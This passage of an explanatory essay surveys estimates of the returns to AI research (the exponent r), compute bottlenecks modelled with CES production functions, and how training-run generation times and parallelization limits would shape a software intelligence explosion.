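and the growth rate of *A* becomes *k*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. The equation has the same form as Ord's general one, with *p* equal to 1 + λ − β. Progress therefore speeds up if λ > β, or *r* = λ/β > 1, and fades if λ is smaller than β.

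Ord uses *r* for this exponent, which crosses 1 at the same point as the ratio but can otherwise differ from it a good deal. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, the ratio is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.05. The values below are all ratios.

The same equation gives a very different result for technology in general. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for the whole economy, so *r* is about 0.3, and a loop that depended on general productivity would fade quickly. But it also calculates that if the AI research workforce kept growing fast for a decade, productivity would rise about fiftyfold, which would otherwise take more than 300 years. So an *r* below 1 means that the loop cannot keep accelerating by itself, but progress could still be very fast for a decade if something else kept adding researchers, such as companies buying more chips.

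### Estimates from the history of AI software

Forethought's March 2025 report, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, relies most on an Epoch AI analysis of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022 the compute needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months. Epoch AI compared this with the growth in the number of researchers in the field and got a median *r* of 1.4, with 90% of the probability between 0.8 and 2.4. The report also quotes Epoch AI's central estimates for four other kinds of software:

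- 0.8 for computer chess
- 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation
- 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error
- 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles of a standard form

Eth and Davidson give these four less weight because they are further from today's leading AI systems.

They also tried a much cruder comparison. The median algorithm in a broad survey of computer science became about 28% more efficient each year, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of about 4, but they advise particular caution about this figure because the numbers of programmers and graduates are only loosely related to the number of people who improve algorithms.

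Later in 2025, Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, published newer estimates for three fields. Their central estimates were 1.26 for image recognition (90% interval 0.73 to 2.09), about 1.2 for reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71), and 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21).

Nearly all the central estimates are above 1, and the one for language models, the most relevant field, is well above it. These estimates suggest that acceleration is more likely than not. But most of the intervals extend below 1, so the data are also compatible with a feedback loop that fades. The intervals also reflect only statistical uncertainty, not the possibility that the researchers measured the wrong things.

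### What the estimates leave out

Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by the number of people who had published papers in a field. Missing a constant share of researchers would not affect *r*, because the calculation uses only the growth rate of labour, not its level. The estimate is off if the number of people left out grew at a different rate from the number counted. Language models, for instance, have benefited from ideas from image recognition. If researchers in neighbouring fields contributed to progress and their numbers grew more slowly, then true research effort also grew more slowly than the count, and the real *r* is higher than the estimate. Including many people who contributed nothing can cause an error in either direction.

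A more serious problem, on the other side of the ratio, is that all these estimates for AI use training efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to train a model to a given standard. But the number of AI researchers depends on running efficiency, meaning how little compute a finished model needs to do a day's work. Forethought estimates that a fourfold gain in training efficiency raises running efficiency two- to fourfold. At the low end, an *r* of 1.4 for training would be only 0.7 for running.

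Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tries to correct this. The main measure is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The underlying study inferred that fall from the prices of models that anyone can download. Because it covers few models and a short period, Tadepalli combines it with three estimates of training efficiency, and arrives at a gain of about 2.5 times a year. Research staff at leading AI companies grew by about 2.4 times a year. In logarithms, the ratio is

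*r* = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07,

with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The running-efficiency measure alone would give about 1.4, so even this result depends partly on the training data it was meant to replace.

Tadepalli also separates efficiency from capability, because extra copies of a system don't help with research tasks it cannot do. The share of tasks that AI can do must therefore grow fast enough too, and recent trends make this condition easier to meet than the one on efficiency. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulated cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The speed of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in none of the cases where efficiency gains were in the slowest fifth, and in 85% of those where they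 were in the fastest fifth.

Measurements of that speed differ widely. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis in which the price of running a model of a given ability fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability. Part of that drop comes from better chips, so the software gain is smaller. Still, the lowest figure is several times Tadepalli's central estimate. Because *r* is so close to 1, a modest error would be enough to change the outcome.

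The historical data also come from years in which compute grew rapidly. Some of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates may have depended on more chips for experiments, or on algorithms that work well only in very large models. If so, *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson's best guess is that *r* is currently between 1 and 4, and would be between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips stopped growing.

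The true value could be higher for two reasons. First, most of the data cover only the main training run, but companies also improve models afterwards with further training and better tools. Second, the equation treats better researchers as equivalent to more researchers. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If a more capable AI can find ideas that no number of weaker ones would find, counting researchers understates what a capability improvement adds. Nobody yet has a good way to include this in the equation.

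### From *r* to calendar time

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, and how quickly it does so depends on the difference between λ and β. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's figures across the three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

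They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. For progress to become ten times faster, software has to double log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 8.5 times, which they round up to nine. The total time is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, AI companies would make a year's progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

Chan and colleagues present this as the result if *r* stays the same and no other bottleneck appears. It also depends on an odd value of λ, 1.40, which would mean that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. In Jones's theory λ is at most 1, because additional researchers get in each other's way. The data determine the ratio λ/β much better than they determine λ and β separately, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 0.6, a value Forethought uses elsewhere, and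 β is 0.43, *r* is still about 1.4, but the acceleration is much gentler. Progress then takes about three years to become ten times faster, and software has to improve about a millionfold (20 doublings) in that time.

The table shows how long successive doublings take in both of these cases, and in one where β is larger than λ.

| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.43 | λ = 1.0, β = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
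| *r* | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 4.0 months | 5.9 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 3.6 months | 7.8 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 2.8 months | 13.6 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 1.8 months | 41 months |
| All nine together | 17 months | 26 months | 13 years |

In the last column, each doubling takes 32% longer than the one before, even though AI is doing all the research. After 17 months, software would have doubled nearly three times, compared with nearly four at today's steady pace.

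In the first column, all later doublings, however many, would happen within two months of the ninth. No one expects this. Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, and that economists have tested equations of this kind only on growth of a few percent a year. The equation also doesn't limit how much work researchers can do in parallel, though they have to solve some problems in sequence. The equation is more trustworthy for the first few doublings than for the last few.

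### Forethought's simulation

Chan and colleagues start their calculation at today's pace, but a company that had just automated its research would suddenly have a much larger workforce. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) includes this initial jump and a ceiling on how good software can get. In its scenario, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies its research labour by 900. The company's compute stays constant, and nobody pauses the work to understand it or check that it is safe.

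Forethought estimated the initial jump in several ways. Five AI researchers estimated that such a workforce would speed up AI progress as a whole by 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5. If software accounts for half of all progress, software would have to improve 10 times as fast to produce that average. When the same researchers judged each source of the speed-up separately, their answers implied 28 times. A simple economic formula gives 15, with 30 times as many researchers multiplying the speed by 2.8 and having them think 30 times as fast multiplying it by 5.5. Both gains are well below 30 because the researchers all share the same chips for experiments. Forethought settled on a lower estimate, with a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements.

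For *r*, it started with Epoch AI's figure for image recognition and changed it step by step:

| Reason for the change | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training makes models more capable as well as more numerous | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for algorithms suited to ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
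| By 2030 they will have found many of the easier improvements | 1.2 |

The simulation draws *r* from a range between 0.4 and 3.6, with this 1.2 as the median.

Most of these steps are informed guesses. The first adjustment matters most, since it doubles *r* based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, *r* would be about 0.6 after the remaining steps, and the loop would fade. Forethought separately estimated a value between 1 and 2 for running efficiency alone, but that estimate leaves out the reductions for fixed hardware. The median of 1.2 therefore depends at least as much on a judgement about how much capability is worth as on measurement.

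The ceiling is even more speculative. Forethought uses an estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning, and assumes that training the first fully automated AI researcher will take about 10²⁸. Matching human learning would then be a ten-thousandfold improvement, which Forethought widens to a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) to allow for uncertainty. It adds another 4 to 10 because human learning is probably far from the best possible. For example, people live too briefly to take in much data for the size of their brains, and they spend most of their time on things unrelated to AI research. The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. Forethought acknowledges that the largest recorded gain in training efficiency is about a hundredfold over three years.

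As software approaches the ceiling, *r* falls steadily to zero. If it starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to the ceiling. With the median ceiling, the acceleration would end once software had improved by a little under two orders of magnitude, though progress would continue long after that.

Forethought ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges. The probabilities below refer to total AI progress at its recent pace, including the part that came from additional compute. Achieving three years of that progress through software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software progress.

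| | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years of progress | about 20% | about 10% |

The feedback loop has surprisingly little effect on the figures for a full year. If the initial jump in speed neither grew nor faded, the results would be almost the same. To fit three years of progress into one, software has to improve six times as fast as before, and the range for the initial jump gives a 60% chance of at least that. The chance of a jump large enough to fit ten years into one is 17%. The loop matters more over four months, where a constant jump would give only about a 21% chance of three years of progress and no chance of ten. The loop produces short bursts of progress that end as software approaches the ceiling.

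Forethought says that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted" and that the distance to the ceiling is especially uncertain. In a version where AI's contribution builds up gradually before full automation, the chance of ten years of progress in one rises to about 30%, probably because that version starts with a higher *r* and more room for improvement. Forethought's broader conclusion is that progress could easily be three times as fast over a year, but that thirty times as fast would take a major change in how AI works. This conclusion holds in every version Forethought tried. It depends mainly on the size of the initial jump, and the evidence for that is a small survey, some interviews and a simple formula.

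Because of the initial jump, alignment researchers would also face rapid progress at first even if *r* were below 1. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes one month. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress slows, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. By their rough estimate, that is similar to the yearly gain AI companies now get from software, better chips and higher spending combined, and it would come when AI systems could already do all of AI research.

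## 2025: would a shortage of computing power stop the acceleration?

Forethought's simulation accounted for the shortage of chips by lowering *r*, the number of times software doubles with each doubling of research effort. Some critics think the shortage would matter much more. A million AI researchers could design a million experiments in an afternoon, but they wouldn't have enough chips to run them all. They could waste less compute, but only up to a point. After that, if each new idea took more experiments to find than the last, progress would slow however clever the researchers became. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, calls this the best objection to a software-driven intelligence explosion.

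### Where research compute goes

Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. It compared its own estimates of what those runs cost with press reports of figures that OpenAI had shown to investors. For GPT-4.5, for example, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took about 12% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Not all of the rest went to testing algorithms, because companies also use compute to generate training data and to train models they never release. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments, so experiments account for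 a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

Companies spend heavily on exploratory experiments, which suggests that they can't find good algorithms by thought alone. But they chose to spend this way when skilled researchers were scarce. With thousands of times as many researchers, they might need far fewer experiments.

### How a bottleneck sets a speed limit

Economists call two things substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as margarine can for butter. Bakers and ovens are closer to complements. A bakery with one oven gains little from a tenth baker, because the oven is already full. The bakers could still schedule the oven better or sell things that need no baking, so the effect of a shortage of ovens depends on how far they can change the way they work.

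Davidson uses a standard formula for this, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

*Y* = [α*K*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)*L*<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>.

Here *K* is compute, *L* is research labour and *Y* is the pace of software progress, all set to 1 at the start. The weight α (alpha) is the importance of compute relative to labour. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. They are perfect substitutes when ρ is 1 and complements when it is below 0.

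Suppose that compute stays at 1 and labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, *L*<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero and only the compute term is left, so the pace can never exceed α<sup>1/ρ</sup>. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, the ceiling is

0.5<sup>1/(−0.2)</sup> = 0.5<sup>−5</sup> = 32.

Even an unlimited number of perfect researchers would make progress only 32 times as fast. The table gives the pace for other values of ρ, again with equal weights. It also gives the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which many economists report instead of ρ and which is below 1 for complements.

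| ρ | σ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 32 | None |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Researchers at Epoch AI had based their argument on an estimate that σ was about 0.7 in American factories. If AI research worked the same way, progress could never become six times as fast. After approaching that speed, it would slow down, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research effort could no longer rise. According to Davidson, economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the speed-up to somewhere between about 2-fold and 100-fold.

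The ceiling also depends heavily on α, the weight on compute. Equal weights mean that 1% more compute helps as much as 1% more labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up only about a third of the cost of training models. If companies spend efficiently, that suggests a weight of about two-thirds for compute, which lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 8 when ρ is −0.2.

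Even without a ceiling, a fixed stock of chips would make an explosion harder. Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out the conditions for one in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If σ is above 1, *r* must exceed 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, *r* must exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 with equal weights and 3 if compute has a weight of two-thirds. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, 1.89, would fall short of both. If σ is below 1, acceleration doesn't last unless ideas get easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

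All this assumes a fixed stock of chips, but the ceiling rises in proportion to compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic in 2026, but Anthropic was still adding compute, which could have hidden one.

### Why factories may be a poor guide

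Davidson gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck in AI research than in manufacturing. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases in which the ratio of labour to equipment varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. The estimates also measure only the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could also become more capable and think faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one, and the median answer was six times.

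Studies that cover longer periods tend to find values of ρ closer to 0, possibly because businesses need time to reorganise around whatever has become abundant. A factory might take years, but fast-thinking AI researchers might need only days or weeks. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and speed up every piece of code. They could also work on improvements that need little compute, such as better tools for existing models. A shortage of compute would stop them only if it blocked all these routes.

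Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. He very tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements would multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year on the same hardware.

Davidson's arguments are good reasons not to apply factory estimates to AI research, but they don't establish a particular value of ρ. He chose −0.2 mainly because he finds lower ceilings implausible, after discussing with AI researchers what they could do with unlimited labour. Someone who expects a severe bottleneck would dispute that judgement. He also says that the difference between −0.2 and 0 matters little until labour has grown enormously. But in the table, a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress 10 times as fast at −0.2 and 32 times as fast at 0.

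### What the history of AI shows

In the discussion that followed Davidson's note, a critic of the CES formula argued that the history of AI rules out a low ρ. Between 2012 and 2025, compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, and the number of researchers by perhaps three or four. If the two were strong complements, the scarcer one should have become a hard limit at some point. For example, suppose ρ is −0.4, compute and labour matter equally today, and labour has grown a thousandfold since 2012. The formula then implies that doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by less than 1%, which hardly anyone who remembers the field at that time would believe.

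One answer to this objection was that prices had also changed by orders of magnitude. Chips became far cheaper while wages rose, so companies would have bought more compute per researcher even if the two were complements. Measuring substitution therefore requires comparing the change in the ratio of compute to researchers with the change in prices. Davidson found the objection compelling against the simple formula and moved further towards values of ρ above −0.2. But he thought the objection was weaker if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models have grown enormously, so the number of such experiments a company can run has not risen by orders of magnitude.

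The critic also imagined a company with OpenAI's chips but whose staff thought ten times more slowly and whose best researcher was only as good as OpenAI's median employee. It would presumably make much slower progress than OpenAI. It would be a strange coincidence if better researchers made a large difference up to exactly the level of OpenAI's present staff and then almost none. Davidson considered this probably the best argument against a bottleneck in large experiments, though not a decisive one. A believer in the bottleneck could reply that the slow company would have little use for more chips, whereas real researchers keep asking for them.

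### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the substitution directly. They collected data on OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. Counting each company once a year, this gave them 27 observations. If a company keeps its costs as low as it can, its purchases reveal how well compute can replace labour:

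ln(*K*/*H*) = σ ln(*w*/*c*) + constant,

where *H* is the number of staff, *w* their average wage and *c* the price of compute. Suppose that wages double relative to the price of compute. With a σ of 2, the company would buy four times as much compute per employee. With a σ of 0, it would not change the ratio at all.

This version gave a σ of 2.58, so compute and labour looked like strong substitutes. Chips had become much cheaper relative to staff, and companies had responded by spending a larger share of their budgets on compute. The second version replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which Whitfill and Wu calculated by dividing its research compute by its training compute. This version gave a σ of −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a σ of 0 would mean that labour cannot replace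 such experiments at all.

The same purchases led to opposite answers because training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper. The cost of a unit of compute fell relative to wages, while the cost of an experiment near the size of the largest model rose. A company that spends a larger share of its budget on something that has become cheaper is probably substituting it for something else, but if the share rises because the price has gone up, the company probably can't do without it.

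The data are too poor to choose between the two with any confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. An error in that ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed, both estimates could be off, especially the second, which in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so part of its very close fit is automatic. The ratio probably did change. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered GPT generation but did not do so for GPT-5, which left more compute available relative to the size of its training runs.

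The first estimate is also fragile. It dropped to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. The 0.89 estimate has a standard error of 0.10, so it is hard to tell apart from 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements. Whitfill and Wu add that if the first version were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely.

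### Do experiments have to grow with the largest models?

Davidson argues that researchers need compute only to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. A software improvement would then increase both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run. If *K* and *L* both double in the CES formula, *Y* doubles too, whatever the value of ρ. Progress would therefore accelerate whenever *r* is above 1, just as it would without a bottleneck. This assumes that efficiency gains help experiments as much as they help finished models, which may not be true.

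The usual reply is that experiments on older models teach researchers little about current ones. As algorithms improve, a company uses the same chips to train a more capable model, and has to test its next ideas on models close to that level of capability. If a useful test takes, say, 1% of the compute used for the largest training run, better algorithms do not let the company run more tests. It could keep some models small and improve those instead, but the lessons might not apply to the large ones.

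Davidson points out that training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips over the past decade, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. But the leading companies were quickly expanding their own compute throughout this period, so they could have kept up their experiments even as the worldwide number fell.

Small experiments have misled researchers at least once. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published rules for dividing a growing compute budget between larger models and more training data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that models needed much more data than these rules implied, and later studies traced the error partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team had tested. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) calculate that a company following the old rules at 2023 scale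 would have needed 3.7 times as much compute for the same result.

### Improvements that pay off only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. The total stayed below 100 times even when they included other studies' estimates for improvements they had not tested.

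They found much of the missing progress by comparing models of different sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM after 2017. In their experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the largest models of 2023 and multiplied three gains:

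352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360.

The first factor is the switch to transformers, the second is the corrected balance between model size and data, and the third consists of improvements that work equally well at any size. On a logarithmic scale, the first two account for 88% of the total. A small developer would have gained far less from the same ideas, about 20-fold by one estimate.

This weakens the case for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, because it supports the suspicion that historical estimates of *r* are too high for a world where compute stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues add that a compute shortage would make such improvements harder to find as well as to use, since an idea that works very well at large scale may look unremarkable in a small test.

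But a fixed stock of chips can still be large. The leading companies already train at scales where replacing the LSTM would bring the full benefit, and an equally good idea found tomorrow could improve their models without new chips. Gundlach and colleagues' method is also evidence against the need for large experiments. They trained models with at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and inferred from the trend how the designs would compare in training runs about a million times larger. If that inference is reliable, AI researchers could use the same method to recognise ideas that improve with scale, but if it isn't, the figure of 3,360 is unreliable too. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the figure is sensitive to the slope of the trend. They also left out experiments on training data and stopped at 2023, before companies began to rely heavily on teaching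 models to reason.

### What would settle the dispute

Later work has not produced a better estimate of σ. Whitfill and Wu repeated their analysis using local wages, to reduce the chance that a company's own success was driving both its pay and its purchases, and got estimates of 2.77 and 0.13. Tadepalli uses values from 0 to 0.83, with 0.61 as the baseline, but takes them mostly from models of the wider economy. These values describe how well one research task can replace another, and Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence on labour and experiments inconclusive, but list compute bottlenecks among the best evidence against an acceleration.

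A reader commented on an Epoch AI newsletter that compute for experiments will obviously be a bottleneck, and that well-known forecasts of a fast takeoff, such as *AI 2027*, already assume this. The newsletter's author replied that the important question is how much the bottleneck matters.

Cunningham and colleagues propose that an AI company test this with a randomised trial, giving research teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute and comparing their progress. This would be expensive with human researchers, so they suggest using AI labour instead. It would be cheaper still for a company to ask its managers how much faster their teams would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

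A doubling is probably too small a change to be informative, though. Under the CES formula with equal weights, doubling labour makes progress 1.41 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 1.38 times as fast if ρ is −0.4. No survey of managers could detect that difference. With a hundred times the labour, progress would be 10 times as fast in the first case and 3.9 times as fast in the second. AI labour makes such a test feasible. A company could also cut some teams' compute to a hundredth, which changes the ratio of labour to compute by the same factor.

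The company would then have to check whether the improvements also worked in its largest models. If teams restricted to small experiments found algorithms that worked just as well at full scale, the case for a severe bottleneck would be much weaker. Training a frontier model to test each candidate algorithm would cost far too much, but companies that test ideas at several sizes before a final run should already have some of the evidence.

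## 2026: how much time and human work each round of improvement needs

Even with plenty of chips, an AI that does research and finds a better way to train models has to wait for a model trained that way. Most estimates of an intelligence explosion use growth equations that leave out this wait, so every improvement adds research labour as soon as it is discovered. Ord shows that including the wait changes the mathematics. The length of the wait, called the generation time, depends on what is being improved. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools, in seconds. Better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's best chips would take decades.

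### Why growth in rounds stays finite

Let *A*<sub>*n*</sub> be an AI system's capability after *n* rounds of improvement, and suppose that each round adds the square of the current capability:

*A*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = *A*<sub>*n*</sub> + *A*<sub>*n*</sub>².

Starting from 2, capability rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after four rounds. This growth eventually outpaces any exponential. But if every round takes the same time, capability never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The continuous version of the same rule, d*A*/d*t* = *A*², would reach infinity in half the time one round takes.

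Infinite growth by a certain date therefore requires infinitely many rounds before that date. This is possible if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is two years. If the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, their length also approaches zero, but too slowly. The third and fourth rounds together take more than half a year, as do the next four, the next eight, the next sixteen and so on, so the total grows without limit.

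| Round | Halving: length | Halving: years elapsed | 1, ½, ⅓, …: length | 1, ½, ⅓, …: years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.33 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1.875 | 0.25 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 1.998 | 0.1 | 2.93 |
| 83 | almost 0 | just under 2 | 0.012 | 5.00 |

Ord proves that capability becomes infinite in finite time only if all the rounds together take a finite time and capability eventually passes every level. In two of his examples, the speed of the rounds matters more than how much each one achieves. In the first, each round multiplies capability by 2<sup>*A*</sup>, a huge gain, but the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓ and so on units of time. Those times add up to infinity, so capability never becomes infinite. In the second, the *n*th round adds only 1/*n* to capability but takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> units of time, and capability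 becomes infinite after about a hundred times the length of the first round.

Nobody expects infinite capability, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero, but his result affects how to read the evidence. Suppose a company measured growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Under the usual equation, growth that speeds up must reach infinity at some date. In Ord's more general model, growth could keep speeding up in this way forever without capability ever becoming infinite. A few months of measurements also cannot settle whether an acceleration will last, since later rounds may behave differently. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, which would show how much further the rounds could shrink.

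### Training runs of three months

If each round of improvement takes some minimum time, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to pass through several phases. Growth is exponential at first, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Eventually the rounds reach their minimum length. If each one still multiplies capability by the same factor, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster. Finally, growth levels off as capability approaches some ceiling, which might be far below the limits of intelligence. Ord finds a constant factor per round plausible but does not claim to have shown it.

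A company that has to train a new model in every round might need at least about three months per round. Suppose each model now takes nine months to produce, including three for the final training run. If AI did everything else instantly, each round would take three months, and the company could complete four a year. If each round doubled capability, the yearly gain would be 16-fold. Cutting the training run to one month would allow twelve rounds a year and a 4,096-fold gain.

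Three-month rounds would also slow the acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculate, in which software doubles nine times in 17 months. Their calculation assumes that each improvement speeds up research immediately. If the AI researchers had to work through each three-month round with the model they had at its start, the nine doublings would take about 25 months by the same equation. Software would improve by 46% in the first round and about fivefold in the ninth. Waiting for training runs gives people more time but makes the jumps between models larger.

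Developers can also improve an AI system without a new training run, by training an existing model further or giving it better tools. Ord doubts that such fast loops could sustain an explosion by themselves, because each changes only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. A model that kept redesigning its own scaffold would probably soon run out of useful changes. AI researchers could also speed up training itself, though presumably not without limit.

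*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that the length of the development cycle limits the acceleration once research itself is fast. In its model, if companies share or copy each other's improvements, the industry as a whole can accelerate even when the loop inside each company is too weak to do so. Monitoring companies one at a time could therefore miss the acceleration.

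If each generation of AI takes some minimum time to develop, growth can't be infinite, but it could still be dangerously fast. If AI made progress ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, people would still face a decade's worth of progress every year.

### How much research can happen at once

Having millions of AI researchers work at once may save less time than the growth equation implies. The equation assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, even if there are already a billion of them. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. For example, no number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, install them and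 test them, probably several times over.

Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, therefore adds a quantity he calls parallelization technology to the model. It covers whatever helps researchers divide up work, do the parts simultaneously and combine the results, such as an accurate simulator or a good system for coordinating AI agents. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them all at once. If this technology improves at least as fast as the workforce grows, the usual conclusions about an explosion hold. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows, but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

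Some computations have to wait for others. A training run consists of many steps, each starting from the result of the last. More chips allow more runs side by side, but shortening a single run takes faster chips or other technical advances. This is one reason to expect a minimum generation time.

The researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. AI systems have some advantages here, because new copies can start with everything the old ones know, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this when AI replaces human researchers. But copies of the same model also share its biases. He suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr did. He thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than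 human ones.

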